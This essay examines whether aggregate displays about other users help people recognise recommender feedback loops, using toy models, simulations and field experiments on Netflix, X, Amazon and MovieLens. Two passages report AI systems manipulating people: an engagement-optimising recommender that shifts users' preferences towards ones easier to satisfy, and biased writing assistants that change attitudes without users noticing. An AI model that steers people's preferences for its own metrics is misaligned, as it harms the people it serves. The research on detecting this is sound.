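# Whether showing people aggregate data about other users helps them recognise recommender feedback loops

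## How recommenders learn from many people, and what it means to recognise a feedback loop

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a person by predicting what that person will respond to. They pick the films on a streaming service's home page, the posts in a social media feed, the next song in an automatic playlist and the products an online shop places beside the one a customer is looking at. Recommender systems learn what to show from records of people's earlier clicks, purchases, ratings and viewing time. What they show affects what people do next, and those actions go into the same records.

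People ordinarily see their own feed but not the other users whose behaviour helped to produce it. Some researchers and companies have built interfaces that show aggregate data about those users, such as averages, clusters or popularity counts, or that show a person how their own clicks affect later rankings. Whether such displays help people recognise the feedback loop they are part of depends a good deal on what "recognise" means, which in turn depends on how the recommender learns.

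### Learning from clicks and ratings

The core of a modern recommender is a scoring function. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a function that takes a user, an item and a context (time of day, device, recent activity) and estimates how useful it would be to show that item to that user. Engineers fit the function to logs of many users' past interactions. To build a feed, the software scores a large set of candidate items and lists the highest-scoring ones in descending order.

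Recommenders learn from ratings, such as four stars for a film, and from behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time, from which the software infers what a person likes. Platforms have largely moved from ratings to behavioural data because ratings predict behaviour less well, according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). The social network X is a current example, and its engineers made the code for its recommender public in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation in xAI's *x algorithm* describes a "For You" feed that combines posts from accounts the person follows with posts from a global pool. One model ranks both by the predicted probability of various kinds of engagement.

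Behavioural evidence is limited because people can click only on what they see. If someone never clicked on an article about beekeeping, they may dislike beekeeping, or the feed may never have shown them one. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias.

Collaborative filtering means recommending to one person what people with similar records responded to. De Pasquale and colleagues give the example of Peter, who likes three films. The software finds three other users who liked the same films and looks at what else they liked. All three liked *Forrest Gump*, so it goes to the top of Peter's list. Two liked *Pulp Fiction*, so it comes second. The software needs no information about the films themselves, such as genre or cast.

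Later systems replaced the search for similar users with a compressed version of the same idea. They give each user and each item a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. The predicted score is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose Peter's list is (0.9, 0.1) and a film's is (0.5, 0.5). The score is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. Over the following month other people watch the film, and retraining on their behaviour changes its list to (0.8, 0.2). Peter's score for it is now 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, so the film moves up his page even though he has done nothing.

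One person's feed therefore depends on the behaviour of strangers, and that person's behaviour affects the strangers' feeds, though less as the number of users grows. Very little of this is visible to users. The numbers the system learns have no labels, and Loepp and Ziegler (2017) point out in *On User Awareness in Model-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that users have trouble understanding the profile the system has learned, why it recommended an item, and what else it could have recommended.

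### A feed can change while taste stays put

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes people's behaviour, and the system then uses data on that behaviour to learn what to output next. Preference shaping is a lasting change in what a person wants, caused by what the system showed them. A feedback loop can occur without preference shaping, but people often confuse the two, partly because both appear on the screen as more and more of one thing.

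A small calculation separates them. Take a feed with two topics, A and B, and let s be the share of A. Let θ be the person's chance of clicking an A item when the feed shows one, and 1 − θ the chance of clicking a B item. Of all the items in a round, a fraction sθ are A items that get a click, and (1 − s)(1 − θ) are B items that get one. Now let the next feed copy the click shares. The odds of A, meaning s/(1 − s), then follow a simple rule:

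new odds = old odds × θ/(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5. Starting from an even feed, s rises to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77 over the first three rounds, and reaches 0.98 after ten. The person's mild lean towards A hasn't changed, so this is a feedback loop without preference shaping.

After one round, the share of A is 0.60, which happens to match the person's taste, so it should stay there. The share keeps rising instead because the recommender counts clicks without dividing by the number of times each topic appeared. A gets more clicks in round two partly because it was shown more often. If the recommender divided clicks by showings, the share of A would settle at 0.60.

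A feedback loop can correct a recommender's errors, so it doesn't always cause distortion. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a recommender that tracks the percentage of recommended items each user clicks. At the start, it underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 50,000 steps of recommending, observing and updating, the error had almost disappeared.

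Now the person's taste can change. After each round, θ shifts a tenth of the way towards the share of A in the feed the person has just seen, while everything else stays as before. De Pasquale and colleagues use the same kind of rule for opinions drifting towards recommended content.

| Round | Share of A, taste fixed at 0.60 | Share of A, taste drifting | θ, taste drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
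| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | 0.77 |

The drifting taste dips slightly at first, because an even feed contains less A than the person likes, and then climbs. By round ten this person clicks on 77 of every 100 A items instead of 60, which is a fairly large amount of preference shaping. The two columns of feed shares still barely differ. Because each feed copies the previous round's clicks, those columns are also the person's click history, so somebody who scrolled back through their own likes would see almost the same pattern in both cases.

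Fixed and drifting taste produce different click rates per showing. Suppose each round has 100 items. At round five, the feed contains about 88 A items in both cases, and the expected number of clicks on them is 53 with fixed taste and 56 with drifting taste. Chance alone moves such a count by four or five. By round ten the gap is wide, at 59 against 77, but a person can recognise it only if they know how many A items appeared and went unclicked, which a watch history or a list of likes doesn't show.

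Platforms keep better logs, but even these are incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, examined 11,440 clicks for which there was a recommendation list from the same day. Only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on the list. Readers evidently reached the rest some other way, and for those clicks the recommendation log has no count of how often the article was shown, which is needed to calculate a click rate.

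### Why a person needs somebody else's record

Suppose the click rate has clearly risen from 0.60 to 0.77. The recommender may have got better at picking good A items for a person whose interest in the topic never changed. An outside event, such as an election or a World Cup, may have caused the rise. Or the feed may have changed the person. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that when software keeps learning, it is hard to tell whether it has become better at predicting its users, their tastes have moved, or it has trained them to behave in ways that score well on its objective. Franklin and colleagues also stress that behaviour and preference cause each other, since people choose what they like and come to like what they have been choosing.

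A recommender's influence on preferences is hard to measure because nobody can observe preferences directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) infer preferences from choices by assuming a particular rule for how people choose among the items on offer. They then estimate how those preferences would have changed under a recommender that picks at random, and use the result to approximate having no recommender. They define influence as the difference between these changes and the changes under the actual recommender.

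The model in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) shows how wide that gap can be. One reader has an opinion between −1 and +1 and receives articles that take one side or the other. The opinion after each article is a weighted average of the reader's original view, the current view and the article's position. The reader clicks more often on articles that agree, and 95% of the time the aggregator shows the side with the better click rate so far. In one setting, the original view is a mild +0.30, and the weights are 15% for the original view, 70% for the current view and 15% for the article. The model's formulas give a long-run average opinion of +0.60 if the aggregator ends up favouring the positive side, and −0.30 if it ends up favouring the negative side. Either can happen to the same reader, depending on luck in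 the early clicks. With articles chosen at random, the average is +0.15.

A reader of this kind could not tell from their own experience that the feed had moved them by 0.45, because they cannot see what would have happened without the recommendations. A comparison group of similar people who did not receive the recommendations supplies that information, but the choice of comparison still matters. In the simulations in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), interest rises a little when a person clicks an item and falls when they pass it over. Under those assumptions, any feed would have changed people's tastes somewhat, because interests run to extremes even when the items are random, though much more slowly.

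*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent example with real people. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic one ended up 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise Republican issues such as immigration and crime than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The study measured political attitudes rather than tastes in entertainment, and partisanship did not change. But because the feeds were assigned at random, the results can show that the feed caused the shift in priorities, which a click history alone cannot.

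People who switched in the other direction, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, showed no comparable change. Part of the reason seems to be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off. So a person who turns personalisation off for a month and feels no different can't conclude that it never affected them.

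Preference shaping is not bad in itself. Someone who gradually came to enjoy jazz through their music service may be delighted. Ashton and Franklin object to the random-recommender baseline because it measures how far a person's preferences have moved, but not whether the person is glad of the change. Finding that out requires asking about what they call meta-preferences, the preferences people have about their own preferences.

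### Three kinds of display

An individual explanation gives one person a reason for one recommendation, or shows that person's own profile. A common example is a row of films headed "Because you watched" and a title. With collaborative filtering, this label is accurate but incomplete, because it doesn't mention the other viewers whose data linked that title to the recommended films.

Aggregate transparency means showing people data about groups of users or the whole user population, such as clusters, averages and distributions. For example, a customer can see from the bar chart of star ratings on a shop's product page how 2,000 buyers felt about a kettle. The chart doesn't show whether those ratings also decide which kettles the next customer sees first. A person can therefore learn a lot about other users from an aggregate display without learning anything about the recommender.

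An own-influence display shows how a person's actions change later rankings, for that person or for others. For example, a guest at a party might tap the arrow beside a song in a shared playlist and, a second later, see it move up two places in the queue that everyone hears. Such a display usually shows only one turn of the cycle. In the two-topic example, one turn takes the feed from 0.50 to 0.60, which looks harmless.

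Designers can combine the three, and some of the more interesting tools do.

### Five things a person may come to know

"Recognising the loop" covers at least five separate pieces of knowledge.

| Level | What the person knows | What that looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software selects the items | "This isn't everything, and other people get something else." |
| 2 | Own behaviour feeds the selection | "I clicked on A, so I get more A." |
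| 3 | Other people's behaviour feeds it too | "I get this because people with records like mine watched it." |
| 4 | The effects build up over time | "A small lean turned into a feed that is nearly all A." |
| 5 | Own tastes have shifted | "I want A more than I used to, and the feed had a part in that." |

The levels are roughly in order of difficulty, though people can reach them out of order. Anyone who has looked at a bestseller list partly understands level three, even without having thought about level two. The two-topic example has no level three because it involves only one person. Levels two and four are easy to confuse, but level four requires understanding the effect of repetition, so a person at that level can explain why the feed keeps changing when their taste does not.

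Many people will agree that algorithms change what the public wants but exempt themselves, and that belief does not count as level five. Saying "it changed me" counts only if it is true. Checking this requires some measure of the person's earlier taste and, to attribute the change to the feed, a comparison with people who had a different feed. A study that only interviews people afterwards can record whether they believe the feed changed them, but it cannot check whether they are right.

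Level one is easy to reach because the evidence is on the screen. Two friends can get there in a minute by comparing their phones, and a heading such as "Suggested for you" makes it obvious. Level five requires a person to compare what they want now with what they wanted a year ago, and they have only their memory to rely on for the earlier wants.

People are poor at remembering what they used to believe. *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change* (Jarrett, 2017) describes two experiments in which the psychologists Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams asked over two hundred students to rate, on a nine-point scale, how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Some weeks later the students read a text arguing for or against it, rated their belief again, and then tried to recall their first rating. Those who read a text against their own position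 changed their minds, and they recalled a first rating closer to their new belief than to the one they had originally reported. The bigger the change, the bigger the error tended to be. It looks as though people work out what they used to think from what they think now. In an account from the researchers' institution, Grand Valley State University, Williams worries that people who miss such changes will take their beliefs to be more fixed than they are. The students held mild opinions on a matter they had not studied, and strong convictions may behave differently, but tastes in videos or music are probably closer to mild opinions.

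People can even lose track of a choice they made moments earlier. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) recounts the original "choice blindness" experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters sometimes handed back the other one as the participant's choice. Participants often didn't notice. If a person will accept a false record of their own preference, then a profile page showing "you like A" gives them little reason to think they ever liked anything else.

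A second obstacle is that the influence passes through the person's own actions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with people who wrote with an AI assistant that offered opinionated suggestions. They felt firmly in control of their text. One, asked directly, did not think the assistant had influenced them. Another said they began by reading every suggestion in full and ended up accepting them half-read. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments on the same situation, with 2,582 participants. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias and of its effect on them. The same suggestions moved people less when they were shown as plain text to read, so part of the effect came from writing the view out as one's own. Using autocomplete for an hour differs from scrolling through recommendations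 for a year, but accepting a suggestion with the tab key is similar to accepting a video with a tap, and both leave the person with a sense of having chosen.

Warnings did not help in those experiments, whether given before or after the task. "Nothing helped," Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. A general warning that the system may influence people still leaves each person to judge whether it has influenced them, with the same memory and sense of control as before.

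Data about other users might help more than memory, because it could show a person how people who started out like them but saw different things turned out. Most aggregate displays leave out this comparison and show users only as they are now, after the recommender has influenced all of them.

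## What records of a whole population reveal about a loop

A company that runs a recommender has records of what all its users clicked and, often, what it had shown them. An interface built on these records could truthfully show several things that no single feed contains. But even complete records cover only one recommender, so they don't show what the same people would have done under another. Some of the most striking charts that could be drawn from them would look much the same if there were no feedback loop.

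### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

Four hypothetical readers each buy ten books a year, eight from a favourite series that none of the others buys and two from a bestselling series that they all buy. A recommender then promotes the bestseller, and each reader switches to buying five books from each series. Each reader's purchases are now split more evenly between series, but the group's combined purchases are split less evenly. All five series used to sell eight copies each, but now the bestseller sells 20 and the others sell five each.

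The Gini coefficient measures how unequally sales are spread across items. It is the average difference in sales between every pair of items (counting each item's pairing with itself), divided by twice the average sales per item. It is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. The coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0 for each reader but rises from 0 to 0.3 for the four together.

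Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) looked for it using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, with purchases sorted into 1,561 product categories. They trained several recommenders on six months of real purchases and then simulated 24 more months. For each purchase, a simulated customer followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose alone. The researchers retrained each recommender every month on the resulting purchases.

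At the end, they compared customers who always followed the recommender with customers who never did. The average individual Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower among those who always followed it, depending on the algorithm, meaning that each person's purchases were more evenly spread. Collective diversity mostly fell, by up to 28%. The largest fall came from the LightGCN algorithm, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories, so customers all spread their purchases over the same 20. The average overlap between two customers' purchases (categories both had bought, divided by categories either had bought) rose by 110%.

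None of those customers could have found this out without seeing other people's baskets, because their own order history would show only a more balanced basket. The pattern didn't hold under NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm tested. Individual purchases evened out the most under NeuMF, but collective diversity ended about where it began, and overlap between customers fell by 33%.

The term "variety" can also mislead, because the individual Gini coefficient covers only things a person has already bought. Somebody who buys nothing but coffee scores a perfect 0. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds listening records from the music site Last.fm. In that data, one algorithm evened out people's listening but brought the music hardly any new listeners. People were dividing their time differently among things they already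 played, so an interface message congratulating them on exploring more would have been wrong.

The results of the 2026 simulations also varied by dataset. On the Amazon data, the collective Gini coefficient under one algorithm rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On the Last.fm data, concentration changed only mildly, and the overlap between listeners never rose by more than about 15%.

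When Barlacchi and colleagues followed the simulated people month by month, individual variety fell steadily at every adoption rate. They conclude that the gain in variety is illusory. However, the recommender did not cause all of that fall. People who rarely followed recommendations narrowed at a similar pace to people who usually did, and on Last.fm the heavy followers still ended up with more even listening. The simulated people also narrow somewhat on their own, because when they choose without the recommender, 40% of the options they consider are their own past favourites and another 40% are whatever is popular overall. Someone in that simulation who looked back through two years of purchases would see real narrowing and could easily blame the recommender too much.

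Simulated customers also have no brand loyalty and ignore price, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. The best evidence from real people suggests a different pattern. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the first day's recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

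Their explanation is that a recommender defaults to hits when it has too little data to predict what else a person would enjoy. A better algorithm needs less data, so it can recommend a moderately popular title to the right people sooner. All the researchers worked at Netflix. They compared a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so the experiment can't show whether having a recommender at all concentrates viewing. It does show that hits' share of viewing can fall while a recommender keeps learning from its users.

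### Subtracting the recommender from a table of ratings

It would be more useful to show people which of their ratings the recommender had influenced. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to identify those ratings from one snapshot of a ratings table, with a row for each user, a column for each item and no dates.

They start by treating the table of observed ratings, O, as the sum of a table of true preferences, T, and a part due to the recommender. These can't be separated without further assumptions, because any rating could belong to either part. So they assume the recommender multiplies the observed ratings by a table of similarities between items. Some people follow its suggestions and agree with them, and others don't. Finding out who did would require interviewing them, so a single probability, α, represents all of those decisions.

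The similarities themselves come from the ratings, once the method has subtracted each person's average and put all items on the same scale. It assumes that the loop leaves those averages and scales roughly unchanged. Writing Tᵀ for T with its rows and columns swapped, and I for the table that leaves another unchanged when multiplied by it, the result is

O = T (I + αTᵀT + α²(TᵀT)² + …)

Each extra term represents another turn of the loop and is smaller than the one before. The final assumption is that the terms shrink fast enough for their sum to converge to a finite value.

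A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the table into separate patterns of taste, each with a strength. One pattern might be that people who like one Indian film tend to like the others. In this model the loop leaves the patterns alone and changes only their strengths. A pattern with true strength t appears in the observed table with strength

o = t / (1 − αt²)

With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.50 appears as 0.67, and a pattern of strength 0.20 appears as 0.21. The loop has inflated the strong pattern by a third and barely touched the weak one. Solving the equation for t reverses this and gives an estimate of the true table:

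t = −1/(2αo) + √(1/(4α²o²) + 1/α)

Sinha and colleagues then compare the estimated and observed ratings item by item. If there was no recommender, the points should lie close to a straight line. They flag ratings that fall far enough from that line, and the share of flagged ratings is the score for the whole dataset.

| Dataset | What could have influenced the ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two versions | No recommender, according to the researchers | 0.04 and 0.05 |
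| Music Lab (songs), download counts hidden | No recommender | 0.11 |
| Music Lab, download counts shown | Other listeners' choices | 0.15 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens (films), smallest version | Recommender | 0.28 |
| MovieLens, largest version | Recommender | 0.38 |

The order is about right, and the method also did well on artificial data where the researchers knew the answer. But songs with no recommender and no visible download counts still scored 0.11. Sites for rating beer and wine scored between 0.15 and 0.22, higher than a collection of food reviews at 0.12, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that shared features such as a wine's age might explain this. If so, ordinary agreement among people can produce scores that look like the effect of a recommender.

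Several of the assumptions look doubtful for a platform today. The method needs the recommender's effect to be small compared with people's own tastes, or the period to be short, but recommendations now account for about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix, according to Aridor and colleagues. The method also uses the same α for everyone, whether they accept every suggestion or ignore them all. The researchers set α to 1 for all the real datasets because that made the differences clearest, so the order of the scores means more than their size. If an app used these scores to tell a member that "27% of your ratings came from us", it would be giving a precise figure for something it hadn't measured.

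The model also assumes that the table of true preferences never changes. Sinha and colleagues call this table a "convenient fiction", and it includes the influence of friends and advertising along with a person's own taste. Because the table is fixed, the method cannot detect preference shaping, even with perfect data. For example, if a recommendation led someone to a lasting love of westerns, the model could not represent that change.

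### When one group's profiles drift further than another's

Averages across all users can hide differences between groups. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a feedback loop using a million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The data covered 4,331 men, who had supplied about three-quarters of the ratings, and 1,709 women. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender gave every user a list, the simulation added items from the list to the user's profile, favouring those near the top, and the recommender retrained on the enlarged profiles.

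They measured how far the mix of genres in each profile had moved from its starting point. With all three algorithms they tried, women's profiles moved significantly further than men's. The women's mix also moved closer to the whole population's starting mix, while the men's moved slightly away from it. Because men had rated more films, the recommendations favoured films that men had rated, and those films then entered the women's profiles.

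A woman in that dataset would see new films appear in her profile, and each might look like a reasonable suggestion. Only a chart that split users into groups would show which way the profiles were heading. Readers could easily mistake that chart for evidence that women's tastes were becoming more like men's. Mansoury and colleagues warn that the loop changes the system's record of people's preferences, which is separate from their intrinsic preferences. The simulated users have no real tastes to change. They accept items according to position on the list, so their profiles probably move further than those of real people who turn down films they don't want.

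Profiles became more alike under every algorithm in that study. In the later simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, similarity increased with some algorithms and decreased with others, so not every loop makes profiles converge.

### Predicting the effect of a different recommender

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before a company launches it. They train a model on past recommendation lists and the choices people made from them to estimate what a person currently wants. To predict the new recommender's effect, they have it produce a list, have the model choose an item, add that choice to the person's history, and repeat. Averaging over many simulated people gives a chart of how a population's preferences would change.

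They tested this on artificial users, whose true preferences they could look up. One recommender picked whatever would do best immediately. Another used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to maximise a reward) to plan for engagement over the whole period. A third did the same but with a penalty for changing users' preferences. The table shows how much the chosen items were worth to the users, judged in three ways.

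| Recommender | By the tastes users ended up with along the way | By the tastes they started with | By the tastes they would have had with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best in the first column, which resembles what a platform ordinarily measures. But the items its users chose had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes, because the recommender had shifted their preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy.

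The researchers could fill in this table because they had defined the users' psychology themselves. When they used the trained model instead, it estimated the long-term recommender's last figure at 2.05, although the true value was −1.09, but it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. So the method may help a company choose between designs, but I wouldn't use it to tell people how far a feed had moved them. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that real people's preferences are likely to change in more complicated ways.

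### Comparison groups that share a recommender

With a randomised comparison group, as in the experiment on X's feeds, researchers don't need to guess how tastes work. Platforms can also directly randomise what people see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment in which researchers randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films or series, and less of everything else. Random assignment let the researchers measure how much viewing depends on what the home page shows.

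Comparing two groups of users can mislead when both groups' data train the same recommender. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment, reported in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), in which a platform showed one group more recently published content. As expected, that group watched more of it. The comparison group also began to watch more recent content, although nobody had changed its algorithm, because the treated group's clicks had entered the shared training data and altered everyone's recommendations. The platform had assigned whole countries to one group or the other, so it is unlikely that people were simply copying their friends.

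This makes the two groups more alike, so the effect of the change is harder to measure. It is also some of the most direct evidence available that strangers' behaviour affects a person's feed. A platform could truthfully tell the comparison group, "Your feed contains more new posts this month because people in other countries clicked on them."

Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li and colleagues analyse an algorithm that always shows the item with the best record so far. By itself, it can get stuck on a mediocre item after a few unlucky early results. When it shares data with another algorithm in a test, the other algorithm tries the alternatives and gets worse results from the bad ones, while the first uses that data without having to try them itself. Keeping the two groups' data separate solves the problem, but each algorithm then has less data to learn from, and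 the company has to train and store two sets of models.

### A bedtime reminder that taught the recommender something else

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied an attempt by one of China's largest short-video platforms to interrupt late-night viewing. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each person once a clip had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

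Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the comparison group. In the treated group's video recommendations, the share of games was also about 4% larger than in the comparison group, and the share of books was about 2% smaller. Both differences lasted through the following eight weeks.

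The researchers think this happened because the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. The reminders prompted new clicks, which the recommender used to adjust their feeds. In support of this, the categories whose recommendations increased most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Live streams, which the feed's ranking didn't control, gained no viewing time.

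The effect is surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, against 2% of the comparison group. If those extra recipients account for the whole effect, one clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled their late-night use. The researchers did not observe the recommender's internal updates, and a habit of staying up later could partly explain why the effect lasted. They also expected the biggest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups with different prior exposure are too small to rule out chance. Some of the treated group's data will also have reached the comparison group's feeds, which would make the measured effects too small.

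Without the comparison group, the platform would have had only a chart of late-night use during a sleep campaign, and could have attributed any rise to a holiday or a popular new series. Users had even less evidence. Someone who saw a singer say goodnight and then found more gaming videos in their feed the following week had little reason to connect the two.

### Which statistics are evidence of a loop

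A popularity chart may reflect a loop but is not evidence of one. Some films please more people than others, so a few would dominate the chart even if everyone chose independently from the full catalogue. A change in the chart is also weak evidence, because hits gained share in most of the Amazon simulations but lost it in the Netflix experiment.

A cluster map draws each user as a dot and places people with similar records close together. It can help someone see that others have records like theirs, and so understand collaborative filtering. But it can't show whether the recommender created the clusters, because people who differ in age, language or hobbies would form clusters even without a recommender.

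| What an interface could show | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Popularity chart or cluster map | How choices are distributed now, whatever the cause |
| One person's choices narrowing over time | A change in behaviour, which may have happened anyway |
| Groups' profiles drifting apart or together | A change in the records, with the cause and any change in taste still open |
| Estimated share of ratings due to the recommender | A loop, if the model's assumptions hold |
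| Different behaviour in randomly assigned groups | An effect of what the recommender showed |
| A comparison group's feed shifting after other people's clicks change | Other people's behaviour feeding the recommendations |
| Random groups choosing differently from the same menu, long afterwards | Preference shaping |

Most experiments don't provide everything the last row requires. Two groups with different feeds will watch different things even if their tastes are identical, as in the fixed-taste version of the earlier two-topic example. To find a difference in taste, the platform would have to offer both groups the same items afterwards and see what they choose, or ask them directly.

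A display built on such a test might read: "A year ago, we gave people with viewing records like yours one of two feeds. Offered the same 20 videos today, one group picks six about fitness and the other picks four." This would accurately describe the feed's effect on a group, but individual viewers still couldn't tell whether it had changed them, because the difference is an average and some members of the first group would have picked six fitness videos anyway.

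## Showing people what others chose: MovieLens and the Music Lab

Everyday apps show people simple data about other users, such as an average star rating, a play count, or a bar chart of other viewers' scores. Designers mostly add this data to help people choose. That is a problem if the data is also meant to reveal a feedback loop, because if seeing what others chose changes what a person chooses, the display becomes part of the loop.

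A display informs people if it helps them predict more accurately what they will think of an item after watching or reading it. It persuades them if it makes them more likely to choose the item, whether or not they then like it. The same chart can do both, so an experiment has to measure the two effects separately.

### A bar chart that made people want to see the film

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, showed 78 MovieLens users 21 versions of a recommendation screen that differed in how they explained the recommendation. Users rated how likely they would be to see the film on a scale from 1 to 7. The most convincing version was a chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film, with one bar each for good, middling and bad ratings. It averaged 5.25, against about 4.5 for a screen with no explanation.

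Other kinds of crowd data did much worse. A screen giving the average rating across all MovieLens users scored lowest, at 3.94. The chart that came closest to showing how collaborative filtering works plotted each similar user's rating against how closely that user's tastes matched the viewer's. It scored slightly below the screen with no explanation, so a designer who kept only the versions that made people want to watch would have dropped it.

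The scores show how willing people were to see a film, but the experiment didn't measure whether they enjoyed it. The highest-scoring chart may also make films look better than they are, because most ratings in the MovieLens data are favourable and the "good" bar is usually the tallest. If 70% of all ratings on a site are good, an ordinary film's chart will show the same share, and anyone who expects an even split will take the film for a hit. Printing the site's usual distribution next to the film's own would fix that.

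In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested whether explanations led people to overrate books. They argued that an explanation should help people judge an item accurately instead of selling it to them. Participants saw an explanation without the book's title or author and guessed how much they would like the book. Then they read a detailed description and rated the book again. If the explanation had informed them well, the two ratings should be close.

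A display that led everybody to guess three stars for every book could have an average gap of zero and still be useless, so Bilgic and Mooney also looked at whether the books people guessed they would like were the ones they later rated highly. The chart of similar users' ratings, the type that had promoted films so well in 2000, was a poor guide to a person's own taste. It led people to overestimate how much they would like the books, while explanations that pointed to the person's own past ratings produced better guesses. People gave the second rating after reading about the book, not the book itself, so it is a rough stand-in for a settled opinion.

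Both experiments measured opinions of films and books, but neither tested whether people better understood afterwards how the recommender worked or how their own ratings would affect other people's recommendations.

### Ratings drift towards the number on the screen

Crowd data can also affect the ratings people give afterwards. Anchoring is the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is seeing believing?* by asking people to rate films again with a recommender's predictions on the screen. People repeated their earlier ratings fairly consistently when they saw no prediction, but when they saw one they tended to rate towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

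Users could detect systems that manipulated the predictions, according to Cosley and colleagues. Konstan, one of the researchers, told Innovations Report that a system that lies gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. But a person may feel that a site's predictions are off without realising that their own ratings have shifted, and the site learns from those ratings.

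People rating a film they saw years ago may be unsure what they thought of it, so they may rely on a displayed rating. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, addressed this problem by having people watch a television programme in the laboratory and rate it straight afterwards. Their ratings still moved towards the system's. The size of the effect depended on how reliable they believed the system to be, so they weren't just repeating whatever number they saw. The result doesn't show whether they enjoyed the programme more or only reported that they had. A change in enjoyment might be a small and perhaps brief case of preference shaping, but if only their reports changed, the recommender now has inaccurate data about tastes that stayed the same.

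In *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, the same researchers compared personal predictions with the all-user averages that shops display, and found that people's own ratings also drift towards the average.

A short calculation shows what happens when such ratings go back into the system. Suppose a viewer's honest opinion of a film is 3.0 stars, the site predicts 4.0, and the viewer moves three-tenths of the way towards the prediction (the fraction is invented):

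submitted rating = 3.0 + 0.3 × (4.0 − 3.0) = 3.3

An engineer who checks the prediction against the rating finds an error of 0.7, although the real error was 1.0. The site looks more accurate than it is, partly because people saw its prediction before rating. The site also uses the 3.3 to predict what similar viewers will like. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues describe this as contamination of users' later inputs. It makes the system's estimates of people's preferences less accurate and lets anyone who can plant a false rating influence the honest ones.

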